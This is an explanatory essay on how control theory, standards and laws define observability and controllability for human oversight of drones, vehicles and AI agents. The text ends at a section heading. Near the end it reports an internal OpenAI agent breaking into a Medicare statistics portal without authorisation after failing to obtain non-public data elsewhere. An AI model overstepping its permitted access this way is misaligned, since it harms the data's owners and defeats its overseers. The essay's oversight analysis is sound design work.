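Kalman's definition of controllability does not include the reporting condition in clause 5.1. A drone that obeys every acceleration command but reports nothing is completely controllable by his definition but not under the clause. Voyager 1 in December 2023 would probably not be controllable under the clause either.

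The difference comes from what the specification means by "control". It adopts an engineering definition in which controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any mismatch. Nobody can do this without an output. Clause 5.1 therefore describes what a person needs to steer by feedback, whereas Kalman's definition requires only that a suitable input exist. Because the specification's term is broader, an engineer who learns only that a system is "not controllable" can't tell whether to repair the reports or the command link.

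The specification also uses "state" differently. A state is a stage or phase of operation, such as low speed or high speed, and designers should be able to identify each one. It should last long enough for tests, qualified people should be able to observe it (through logs, for example), and a defined set of operations should bring the system into it. The specification acknowledges that the list of identified states may be incomplete. Nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Kalman's rank tests, by contrast, begin with a complete list of the state variables.

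ISO/IEC define an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The listed causes include communication interruption, system defects, limited resources and security problems. A drone that loses only its downlink no longer meets the reporting condition, but it is not out of control under this definition because it can still receive and execute instructions. It may still count as unsafe, because the specification classes uncertain states as unsafe.

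ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses "controllability" in a third way, to mean the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with help from external measures. The people involved include the driver, the passengers and anyone near the vehicle. Engineers assess controllability for a particular hazardous event, sometimes in tests with drivers. Suppose a faulty cruise control accelerates a car and the driver can't switch it off. If the driver can brake in time, the event is controllable even though the cruise control is not. The definition doesn't mention observation, but people rarely react in time to something they haven't noticed.

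### Two legal texts

According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, the opening paragraphs of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

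Points (a) to (c) mainly concern knowledge. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Points (d) and (e) concern intervention. Under (d), overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Under (e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

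Overriding an output works well for a system that recommends whom to hire, because a person can substitute another decision before anyone acts on the recommendation. A moving machine may already have acted, which leaves the operator to rely on the stop procedure in point (e). That procedure is much narrower than directability, because it lets the operator stop the machine but not send it on a different route.

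These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The 2012 edition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It listed degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

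That edition's rules for the interface also contained both of the operator's requirements. The interface had to be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

Its rule on lost communications applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. An operator selects the targets for these weapons. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule limited what the weapon could do without the operator, but it did not restore the operator's control. It also did not forbid an attack on a target the operator had already selected, so an operator who noticed a mistake after the link failed might be unable to prevent the attack.

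The Department of Defense updated the directive in January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes that update as pending and recommends tightening the definitions.

### Conditions for effective oversight

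Sterz and colleagues' two conditions, epistemic access and causal power, are broader than observability and controllability. Epistemic access means knowing enough about one's decision situation, including what the system is doing and what the risks are, as well as which interventions exist and what each would do. An operator who can read every variable on a drone but does not know how it reacts to a "land" command may therefore lack epistemic access.

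Causal power is the ability to affect the relevant part of the world enough, whether that part is the system or only its effects. Someone who can clear the street beneath a falling drone therefore has causal power without sending it a command. How much power is enough depends on the context. In Sterz and colleagues' examples, a factory robot might need a stop button, while a person overseeing a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard its recommendation.

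They also list factors they expect to help or hinder each condition. Intervention options contribute to causal power, while understandable systems and interpretable outputs contribute to epistemic access. A system the operator can adapt may help with both, and severe time pressure can undermine both. These expectations are based on reasoning rather than measurement, but they support designing for the two conditions separately.

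*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a different distinction, between "control" and "oversight". Control is operational and takes place before or during operation, as when an engineer programs a speed limit or an operator orders a stop. Oversight belongs to management or governance, or takes place after the event, as when an auditor reviews logs. The boundary isn't sharp, because the paper also counts live monitoring by a person, which happens during operation, as "active oversight".

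Human control and oversight both require observation, so the distinction between them does not separate observing a system from acting on it. Control also requires action. Oversight may consist only of finding out what went wrong, but oversight meant to prevent harm also requires control. The ISO/IEC specification likewise calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

In Manheim and Homewood's example, people inspect the products of an automated factory line and reject the bad ones. A manager can describe this arrangement either as an automated system under outside oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood think the choice affects how people manage the system, and they want organisations to document the choice.

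The definitions compare as follows:

| Source | What people must be able to know | What people must be able to change | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | The state, from a finite record of inputs and outputs | The state, from any value to any other | Separate properties |
| Christoffersen and Woods | What the machine is doing and will do next | The machine's activities, fluently | Separate; observability includes prediction |
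| Johnson and colleagues | The machine's relevant status and its likely actions | Its behaviour, through commands, advice or warnings | Separate; prediction is a third property |
| Flach and colleagues | The states of the organisation | Those states | Separate, but linked by feedback |
| ISO/IEC | The system's states, as far as control requires | Those states, through instructions | Both are conditions of controllability |
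| ISO 26262 | Enough to react in time (implied) | The outcome of a hazardous event | Only avoiding the harm counts |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Capacities, limits, operation and output: points (a) to (c) | Use, output and operation: points (d) and (e) | Separate points in one list |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | The system's status | Whether its functions are active | Both are interface requirements |
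| Sterz and colleagues | The decision situation, including what each intervention would do | The system or its effects | Separate conditions; effective oversight needs both |
| Manheim and Homewood | Failures, in time to act if the aim is prevention | The system's operation | Control needs both; oversight may only observe |

### A delivery drone that can only land

Suppose a delivery drone's operator has a display that shows video, position, battery condition, the planned route and the reason for every change of plan. The operator's only command is "land", which makes the drone descend vertically from wherever it is. On one flight, the battery starts to overheat while the drone is above an empty field. On another, it overheats while the drone is above a busy motorway, and the safe course would be to fly 100 m further and land on the grass.

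Under some of the definitions, the result is the same for both flights. In Kalman's terms, the drone is completely observable but not completely controllable, because the operator can send it only to the ground directly below. Christoffersen and Woods would find good observability and poor directability, because the operator can end the flight but not redirect it. The result is much the same in Flach and colleagues' terms, because the operator can monitor every state but can command the drone to move to only one. The drone's interface would also have the status feedback and means of deactivation that the 2012 weapons directive required.

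The drone also meets both conditions in clause 5.1 of the ISO/IEC specification, because it represents its states to the operator and executes an instruction that changes them. A later clause is stricter and requires effective control to work as intended, use the right control points (the parts of the interface that accept commands), and have acceptable side effects. The drone meets that standard if it lands in the field, but not if it lands on the motorway.

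Under the other definitions too, the answer depends on where the drone is or what the operator has to do. Sterz and colleagues would find that the operator has sufficient causal power when the drone is above the field, but not when it is above the motorway. The "land" command changes what happens, so it is not a pseudo-option, but above the motorway it does not avert the danger. Article 14 of the AI Act, if it applies to this drone, also requires a halt in a safe state, so the command would be adequate only above the field. For Johnson and colleagues, the answer depends on the operator's job. A single landing command may be enough for someone who only has to end dangerous flights over farmland, but not for someone who has to rescue deliveries in a city.

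Controllability in ISO 26262 includes the reactions of people nearby, whom the other definitions mostly ignore. The standard does not cover drones, but by its definition, the motorway drivers' reactions would count towards controllability if they could see the drone coming down and brake in time. Relying on those reactions would be unwise at motorway speeds.

Manheim and Homewood would class the landing order as control and a later review of the flight log as oversight. If the fault occurs over the motorway, the operator can record it for that review but cannot prevent the harm. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the operator watches every flight and detects every fault, but landing is the right remedy for only 60% of faults, the result is 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. A better display could not raise this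 result, but a command to fly to a safer landing place could.

An autonomous system in the field may still need human help after it lands or stops safely. Manheim and Homewood describe a driverless car whose failsafe is to pull over and wait for instructions. Its designers assumed that someone would be there to notice an error, but that may no longer be true if the car starts carrying parcels with no one inside. A drone that lands in a dry field with a hot battery also needs someone to come and deal with it.

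Having only one command may also affect how operators see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. The screen showed six actions each time, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always selectable in the first nine situations, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

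Participants with one option made better decisions than the other groups in the first nine situations, and they decided faster. But after the crash, they felt less responsible for the outcome. They also felt less knowledgeable, although all groups had the same information about the drone's condition. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

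These were self-reports, probably from people with little experience of drones, after a simulation with no real consequences. The participants' better decisions also do not carry over to the landing-only drone. In the experiment, the AI chose the remaining option to suit each situation, so selecting it in the first nine situations was very unlikely to be a mistake. The landing-only drone offers only the command to land, wherever it is, and an operator who quickly selected it over the motorway would endanger the drivers below.

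## Applying the definitions to a human operator

Standards and laws list what an operator must be able to know and change, but they contain no calculation like Kalman's rank tests. It would be convenient if an engineer could run those tests on a machine, its display and its commands to find out whether a person can oversee it. The argument is that an operator has to know what the system is doing and be able to change it. Formal observability means that the outputs determine the state, and formal controllability means that inputs can take the state anywhere. It would follow that a person can oversee a system if and only if it has both properties.

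This argument rests on four premises:

- The system has a state that someone can write down.
- The operator's display and commands correspond to the output and input of the model.
- A person can do what the formal observer and controller do.
- A system that passes both rank tests needs nothing more.

The premises about the state, the display and the person hold with some changes, and engineers have developed the revised versions into a method for designing displays. The premise that nothing more is needed is false.

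### Writing down the state

The state of the drone on a line consists of two numbers. A power grid's state has far more, but engineers can still list them. Systems that learn from data seem different because, according to the ISO/IEC specification, nobody has a complete list of the states of a deep-learning model. The rank tests cannot be applied without such a list.

The objection is partly right. A software agent built on a language model does have a state in the control-theory sense, which includes the model's parameters, the text it is working from and any files it has saved, and someone could copy all of this to a disk. But nobody can check every possible value of that state and mark the ones that lead to harm, and the websites and programs the agent uses also affect what happens next. The state also changes in a highly nonlinear way, so the matrix form of Kalman's tests does not apply.

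*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) accepts that an operator cannot know all the behaviours of a complex system, because there are too many. It requires only that the operator's knowledge be sound, meaning true, and adequate, meaning enough to always tell when the system is violating its specification. In its model, an operator can distinguish two situations only if the available information differs between them. The paper's example is a warning light for low brake fluid. While a reliable light is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level but not whether it is leaking. If the light may be broken, the driver doesn't even know that the level is acceptable.

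To check whether an operator has adequate information, a designer looks for bad situations that the operator cannot tell apart from good ones. This is easier than listing every state, but it still requires a clear idea of what counts as bad. A car's designers can mark the level on a reservoir below which the fluid is too low. The specification for a software agent may be one sentence of ordinary language, in which case someone has to judge whether a particular action violates it.

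Another reply concerns machines that learn while a person uses them. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) treats a robot and its assisting software as a single system that the person controls. The system's state includes what the software learns about the person, and its dynamics include how the software learns. This works well for the software analysed in the paper, which learns only one probability for each of the person's possible goals, but it does not make a network with billions of parameters any easier to analyse.

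Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He quotes Chong, a control engineer, who traced the AI control problem to "the lack of controllability of machines". Chong thought it a legitimate problem for control engineers, not very different in principle from those in their textbooks, but Yampolskiy thinks it has no solution. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. A machine that rewrites its own rules poses a special difficulty for the definitions because it has no fixed matrix A, so a test result may be out of date by the next day. If developers change a system only between tasks, they can at least repeat their tests after each change.

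### A light that showed the command

A display is an output in Kalman's sense only if what it shows depends on the system's state. One indicator in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not meet this condition.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of Three Mile Island's second reactor opened correctly when the pressure rose. It then failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room, installed after the valve had stuck open a year earlier, showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours. Meanwhile, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100 because they feared that the system was overfilling. Much of the reactor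 core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged.

Let x be the valve's position and u the signal sent to it. A position indicator would have displayed y = x, but the light displayed y = u. Control engineers often write the output equation as y = Cx + Du, where D describes any direct effect of the input on the output. For the light, C was 0 and D was 1, so it did not measure the valve's position. It would still have been right whenever the valve obeyed the signal, so a test with a working valve would have found no fault. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary 28 Mar 79* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

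The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve. In September 1977, a valve of the same kind as the leaking one had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff there closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. That incident had no serious consequences, although the reactor was also running at only 9% of full power. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not close the block valve in time because they did not know they needed to.

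Designers can easily repeat this mistake in software. A control panel might list an agent as "stopped" as soon as the stop request leaves the operator's computer. Designers can test for this by disconnecting the agent and sending the request anyway. If the panel still changes to "stopped", it is displaying the operator's request rather than the agent's state.

### The display as an output matrix

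*Assessing information availability for user-interfaces of shared control systems under reference tracking* (Oishi, 2014) examines whether a display lets an operator reconstruct and predict the states that matter for a task. It treats the operator as a special kind of observer, constrained by recommendations from human-factors research. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a procedure for choosing what to display.

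In their model, the operator supplies a desired course and the automation works out the inputs needed to follow it. The designer chooses which readouts to include, each as a row of the output matrix C. Their example is a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera that turns independently. Its state consists of its position, speed, acceleration and camera heading, in that order. The first input changes the acceleration and the second turns the camera. The only nonzero entries of the matrix A are a 1 in row 1, column 2, which sets the rate of change of position equal to the speed, and a 1 in row 2, column 3, which sets the rate of change of speed equal to the acceleration. The only nonzero entries of B are a 1 in row 3, column 1 for the first input and a 1 in row 4, column 2 for the second.

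With one possible readout for each quantity, the designer can choose among 15 displays, not counting a blank one.

The procedure begins with the task, which Vinod and colleagues describe by requiring a function of certain readouts to be at least zero, either always or eventually. The robot must always keep its speed at or above a minimum, so the function is the speed minus that minimum and uses only the speed readout.

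Next, the designer works out what an operator could learn from each display. Vinod and colleagues start from the usual account of situation awareness as perceiving what matters, understanding it and projecting how it will develop. They take this to mean that the operator can work out the quantities the task depends on and how those quantities are changing. They assume that the operator can follow a readout and its successive rates of change, stopping before the first rate that an input directly affects, and can combine these quantities in weighted sums. A position readout therefore gives the operator position, speed and acceleration, while a speed readout gives speed and acceleration. Acceleration and heading readouts each give only the quantity displayed, because an input acts directly on its rate of change.

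The *user information index* is the number of independent quantities the operator can obtain in this way. For a single readout s, it is the rank of the matrix with rows s, sA, sA² and so on, up to the same stopping point. For several readouts, it is the rank of their matrices stacked together.

A display is sufficient for the task if adding the task's own readouts would not increase the index. In that case, the operator can already work out everything that those readouts would show. The robot's displays include these:

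| Display | Index | Index after adding speed | Sufficient for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Position | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | No |
| Camera heading | 1 | 3 | No |
| Acceleration and heading | 2 | 3 | No |
| Position and heading | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The operator can't infer the speed from the camera heading. Acceleration is more closely related, but it shows only how the speed is changing. Two robots that start at 1 m/s and 5 m/s and then accelerate identically will have identical acceleration readouts. Of the 15 displays, 12 pass, and the table includes all three that are insufficient.

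Finally, the designer looks for the smallest sufficient display. Either the speed or the position alone is enough. Vinod and colleagues add the condition that the less an operator trusts the automation, the higher the index must be. This rule rests on their assumption that operators who distrust the automation benefit from more information. If the required index is 3, the position readout is still enough but the speed readout is not. If it is 4, the smallest sufficient display shows position and heading. They suggest using a questionnaire about trust to set the required index.

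A designer can't check every possible display for a large system, because thirty possible readouts allow more than a billion combinations. Vinod and colleagues prove that readouts have diminishing returns. Adding speed to the robot's blank display raises the index by 2, but adding it to a display that already shows position raises it by 0. A program can therefore build a display by repeatedly adding whichever readout raises the index most. This method guarantees a limit on how much larger than necessary the final display can be. They applied their methods to a standard test model of a power grid with 118 nodes.

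Formal observability can be more than an operator needs. With only a speed readout, the robot's observability rank is 2 out of 4, so it fails Kalman's test, but the operator can still see everything needed to keep the robot above its minimum speed. Passing the test would require readouts of both position and camera heading, which the operator does not need for this task and which would take up attention.

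### How limited the observer should be

Kalman's test assumes that an observer can account for known inputs, but the user information index does not assume this of a person. With an autopilot, the drone that reports only its speed has an observability rank of 2 but a user information index of 1. The index is lower because the drone's rate of change of speed depends directly on the commanded acceleration, so the calculation stops at the speed itself.

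In another way, the index assumes too much of the operator. Suppose the robot's position readout shows 12.0, 18.1, 24.4 and 30.9 m at one-second intervals. An operator could subtract neighbouring values to get average speeds of 6.1, 6.3 and 6.5 m/s, and subtract again to get an acceleration of 0.2 m/s². Few people would manage this while doing anything else. The position and speed displays tie as the smallest sufficient choice, but a designer who wants the operator to watch the speed should display the speed. Vinod and colleagues consider only what information a display contains and presume that designers will present it well.

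Moses and Shamo include the limits of human reasoning in their model. They distinguish between what the operator can read on the interface and the inferences the operator has learned to make about the system, and they limit how many inferences the operator can make at one time. They argue that people's capacity for such reasoning is small and shrinks under time pressure. If the robot's operator could make only one inference at a time, they could work out the speed from the position readout, but not the acceleration. Experiments with people would have to determine how many inferences operators can actually make.

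### Predicting the next state

An operator can know a quantity's value without knowing how it is changing. Vinod, Summers and Oishi separate the two in *User-interface design for MIMO LTI human-automation systems through sensor placement*, which presents an earlier version of the method. The user-observable space contains the quantities the operator can work out from the display, and the user-predictable space contains those whose rates of change the operator can work out. A display is adequate only if both spaces contain everything the task depends on. They applied this version to the remote operation of a fleet of drones.

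The two spaces differ when a hidden quantity affects a visible one. Suppose a drone carries a load on a cable, and the display shows the drone's speed but not the angle of the cable. The operator knows the current speed, but the load is pulling on the drone, so the speed a second later depends on the angle. Vinod and colleagues also require the display to show what the automation is trying to do, because otherwise the operator cannot work out how the visible quantities will change. Even then, their general result guarantees prediction only where the hidden quantities have no net effect. To get a simpler test, they assume the hidden quantities do not affect the visible ones.

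The 2020 version instead assumes that the automation is correctly designed and follows the operator's chosen course, so the operator can predict the system's behaviour from that course. This assumption is reasonable in normal operation, but it fails when the automation is at fault, as when MCAS acted on a false sensor reading in the 737 MAX. An engineer who relies on the test should therefore also check the display with the automation behaving wrongly.

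Prediction also has to account for the time an operator spends thinking. *Delay-incorporating observability and predictability analysis of safety-critical continuous-time systems* (Eskandari, Dumont and Wang, 2015) adds a processing delay to both spaces. Suppose an operator takes half a second to read and interpret the position of a drone flying at 6 m/s. By then the drone has moved 3 m, which the operator can correct for if its speed is constant. If the drone may also have accelerated at up to 4 m/s² in that time, the corrected position can still be wrong by half a metre.

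The operator can remove that last error only by knowing which inputs acted during the delay. Eskandari and colleagues therefore distinguish operators by how much they know about their own current input and its rates of change. They also assume that the operator has no information beyond the display. This assumption fits a remote operator better than someone standing near the drone, who can hear its motors. Their analysis includes only the operator's own delay, and a data link adds more.

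### Displays for systems with modes

Rank tests apply to quantities that vary continuously, but many machines also switch between distinct modes. Suppose the hovering delivery drone has a "continue" button, which sends it on its way if it is waiting for traffic but lowers the parcel if it is ready to unload. If the display shows "hovering" for both modes, the operator will sometimes get different results from pressing the button in what looks like the same situation, so a perfectly predictable machine can seem to behave at random.

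For systems described entirely by modes and the events that switch between them, engineers can look for such problems with a computer search. Matni and Oishi's *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* cites a 2002 paper by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, *Formal verification of human automation interaction*, as one of the successful applications of verification to these systems. Vinod and colleagues describe using such methods to check a model of the system for mode confusion, in which an operator mistakes one mode for another, and to find the smallest adequate display by merging modes. The drone's two hovering modes need separate labels, but its designers might use one label for "returning with an empty hold" and "returning with a low battery" if the operator's commands had the same effects and the operator had the same job in both.

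Hammond's (2014) master's thesis, *Observability of user-interfaces for linear hybrid systems under collaborative control*, covers systems that combine modes with continuous quantities. It gives conditions under which an operator can tell both the current state and the next one when the operator triggers some events and the automation triggers others. Hammond applied these conditions to a model of an aircraft's pitch, climb and descent under a flight management system. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a display that meets them is adequate under the model's assumptions, but one that fails them may still be adequate.

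### Commands that pass through assisting software

Software may change a person's commands before they reach the motors. In shared autonomy, the software uses the operator's commands to estimate how likely each goal on a fixed list is to be the one the operator intends. It then chooses the action that is best on average across those goals, giving more weight to the likelier ones. This helps people who know where they want a robot to go but cannot steer it well.

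Aronson and Short show that the method also limits what the operator can make the robot do. The software never chooses an action if another would be at least as good for every goal on the list and better for one of them. Therefore, no command from the operator can produce such an action, even if the robot's motors could perform it.

Aronson and Short find that, in open space and with a simple measure of progress towards each goal, the limit on the operator's control is geometric. Suppose a drone's software knows three landing sites. If the drone is outside the triangle they form, it flies towards the triangle whatever the operator does, though the operator can influence the direction of approach. Inside the triangle, the operator can stop the drone anywhere by making the software more or less confident about each site, but cannot take it outside again, even to reach a better site just beyond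 the triangle. Aronson and Short compare this indirect control to driving a car while controlling its speed only through cruise control.

For the operator's controllability, B must therefore describe the whole path from the joystick to the motors. A rank test that used only the motors' effect on the drone would show full controllability even though the operator lacks it.

The software can also slow an operator's change of course, because it keeps adding up evidence about the operator's goal. Suppose each command towards site 1 triples the odds that the operator wants site 1 rather than site 2, and each command towards site 2 does the reverse. After 100 commands towards site 1, an operator who changes course must give 100 commands towards site 2 before the software assigns equal odds to the two sites. Aronson and Short propose that the software gradually give old evidence less weight. If it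 multiplied the accumulated evidence (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.8 before each update, four commands would be enough to make site 2 the likelier goal, however long the operator had been heading for site 1. They leave testing such changes with users to future studies.

### Safe sets under shared control

An operator who shares control with automation may need to help it, leave it alone or avoid working against it. Matni and Oishi calculate which of these applies in each state. Their example has the same A and B as the drone on a line, so we describe it using the drone. The drone must stay within 5 m of the mark and below 5 m/s. The automation can accelerate or brake it at up to 3 m/s², and the operator can add up to 3 m/s² in either direction.

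Suppose the drone is 4 m from the mark and moving away at 3 m/s. If the operator does nothing, the automation stops it after 1.5 m, half a metre past the limit. If the operator adds maximum braking, the drone stops after 0.75 m, within the limit. If the operator instead pushes outward at 2 m/s², the drone travels 4.5 m before it stops.

Matni and Oishi sort all the states in this way. A state is safe if the automation can keep the drone within the limits even when the operator works against it, up to a chosen strength. It is marginally safe if the automation can do so when the operator does nothing. It is recoverably safe if the drone can stay within the limits only with the operator's help. If the chosen strength is 2 m/s², as in their example, a drone moving away from the mark at 3 m/s has the following limits:

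| Distance beyond the mark | Classification | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 m | Safe | Push in either direction at up to 2 m/s² |
| 0.5 to 3.5 m | Marginally safe | Leave the controls alone |
| 3.5 to 4.25 m | Recoverably safe | Help the automation to brake |
| More than 4.25 m | Unsafe | Nothing that will keep the drone within 5 m |

The controllability rank is 2 at all of these distances, so the operator cannot use it as a warning. Matni and Oishi propose a display that shows which kind of state the system is in. From a single label, the operator would learn what the automation can handle alone and when it needs help.

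The approach came from a study of an accident in which the crew of a passenger aircraft accidentally switched it into a semi-automatic mode during a manual landing. Together with the pilot's own input, this put the aircraft into an unsafe configuration in which only some commands were safe, and the crew did not know it. When they tried to abort the landing, they commanded the nose up, which was the wrong command in that configuration. The aircraft responded by climbing too quickly, and it stalled.

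Even "recoverably safe" may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the operator reacts at once. The operator of the drone that is 4 m from the mark and moving away at 3 m/s has less than 0.2 s to begin full braking, and people usually take longer than that to react to even a simple signal. Designers could include a reaction time in the calculation, which would shrink the region in which the display shows that the operator can still help.

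### A stop command for an aircraft in flight

Formal controllability, like formal observability, requires more than oversight usually needs. The operator of a cleaning robot only needs to always be able to bring it to some acceptable state in time, provided it can stay there. The operator does not need to be able to give it every combination of position and speed. A single "stop" command may be enough, because standing still on the floor is usually safe.

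An aeroplane has no safe stopped state in the air. Suppose a fixed-wing survey drone is flying 120 m above the ground at 20 m/s, and loses 1 m of height for every 10 m it glides. If "stop" switches off the motor, the drone will reach the ground in about a minute, roughly 1.2 km away. That may be acceptable over farmland, if something can still steer it towards an open field, but not over a town. If "stop" shuts down the flight computer, the result is likely to be worse, because the computer keeps the wings level.

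A more useful "stop" would end the survey but leave the motor and the autopilot running, so that the drone circles where it is. This would give the operator time to think, but the battery limits that time. If the drone has 20 minutes of power left and the nearest landing site is 8 minutes away, the operator must order the landing within 12 minutes. The drone would need both a "circle" command and a "land at this site" command, but the operator would not need to control every part of its state.

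Stopping a software agent is usually safer, but it can still cause problems if done at the wrong moment. If an agent is moving a company's records between two servers, an immediate halt may leave each server with only some of the records. The agent's designers might therefore provide one command that halts it immediately and another that lets it finish or undo the current step first.

### Information that arrives too late

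The definitions are also too weak for oversight, because neither includes a deadline or any limit on what a person can attend to. Formal observability requires the record to be finite, but a finite record can still span hours or contain more than an operator can read. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. Investigators later reconstructed events that the operators had not understood at the time. Much of the information they used came from a data recorder that the reactor's supplier had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed.

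Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI software agent was researching medical spending, as it had been asked to. It lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

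OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, to say it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised for this and for its handling of the response.

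OpenAI was running the agent itself, so its staff could presumably have stopped it in June. But the ability to stop an agent doesn't help when nobody knows there is a reason to use it. The company had enough records to find the break-in afterwards, but by then the data had left the portal.

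## How delay and lost messages affect observation and control

A working data link can still deliver messages late or lose some of them, and either fault can affect one direction without the other. Faults on the downlink leave the operator with an old or incomplete view of the machine, while faults on the uplink make commands act late or not at all. A delay of half a second can be too long for someone driving a car by remote control, whereas OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare break-in almost eight weeks after it happened.

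### A remote car at 50 km/h

*SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni, 2023) divides the delay in remote driving into two parts. The downlink delay includes the time to expose, compress, transmit and decode each camera image. The uplink delay includes the time a command spends on the network and the time the car's steering or brakes take to act on it.

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m every second. If the downlink delay is 200 ms, the car is 2.8 m beyond the place shown on the operator's screen. Suppose a child steps into the road and the operator takes one second to react. The car travels another 13.9 m before the operator presses the brake pedal. With an uplink delay of 100 ms, it travels 1.4 m more before it starts to brake. In total, the car travels about 18.1 m before braking, of which 4.2 m is due to link delay.

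Those delays are realistic, although some links are slower. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports an average delay of 202 ms from camera to screen for a Kia Soul driven over a 5G network. The network round trip averaged only 47 ms, which suggests that handling the video took most of the time. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports about 100 ms from the operator to the vehicle and 300 ms in the other direction. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports delays of 180 to 550 ms on a long-distance video link in an industrial district, depending on the terrain and radio interference. At 50 km/h, a 550 ms delay means the car is 7.6 m ahead of where the screen shows it.

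Which delay matters depends on the task. The downlink delay affects an operator who is only watching. The uplink delay affects an operator who tells a drone to start filming when a train is due, but the operator can allow for it by sending the command early. When the operator reacts to something on the screen, the two delays add up.

Operators can't easily tell the image delay from the command delay, because they experience only the total time between turning the wheel and seeing the view turn. To measure each delay separately, Prakash and colleagues time-stamped every image and command and compared each stamp with the time of arrival. This method requires the clocks at the two ends to agree.

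A constant, known delay does not remove formal observability or controllability. The operator can still work out the present state from an old report and the commands sent since, and can still choose inputs that bring the system to any state. Hespanha and Mesquita, in *Networked Control Systems*, note that engineers can include such a delay in the model of the machine. But working out the present state is difficult for a person who has to do it while the machine is moving.

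### Overcorrecting, slowing down and waiting

An operator who reacts to a vehicle's old position may correct an error that has already shrunk. Prakash and colleagues warn that long delays can cause operators to overcorrect, so that the vehicle swings from side to side and may become unstable.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the operator of the drone on a line sets its speed towards the mark, at k metres per second for every metre of distance on the display. If the total delay is τ, the distance x follows

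dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

The drone approaches the mark without overshooting if kτ is at most about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the one before. Above 1.57 the swings grow. With k = 1 per second, a delay of 0.3 s causes no overshoot, a delay of 1.3 s makes the drone overshoot a few times, and a delay of 2 s makes it unstable. With a 2 s delay, the operator can stop the swings from growing by halving k, but the drone then approaches the mark more slowly.

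Zhang and colleagues mention two simple ways to cope with a long delay, driving slowly and a strategy called move-and-wait. In move-and-wait, the operator makes a short move, stops, and waits until the screen shows the result before making the next one. Waiting works because an old picture of a stationary robot still shows where the robot is. However, each move adds a wait of at least one round trip. If the round trip takes 2 s, a task with 30 moves includes a minute of waiting. Zhang and colleagues consider this inefficiency unacceptable in most cases. The strategy also needs surroundings that don't change much during the wait and a machine that can safely stand still between moves, which a fixed-wing drone can't do.

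### How much delay drivers can handle

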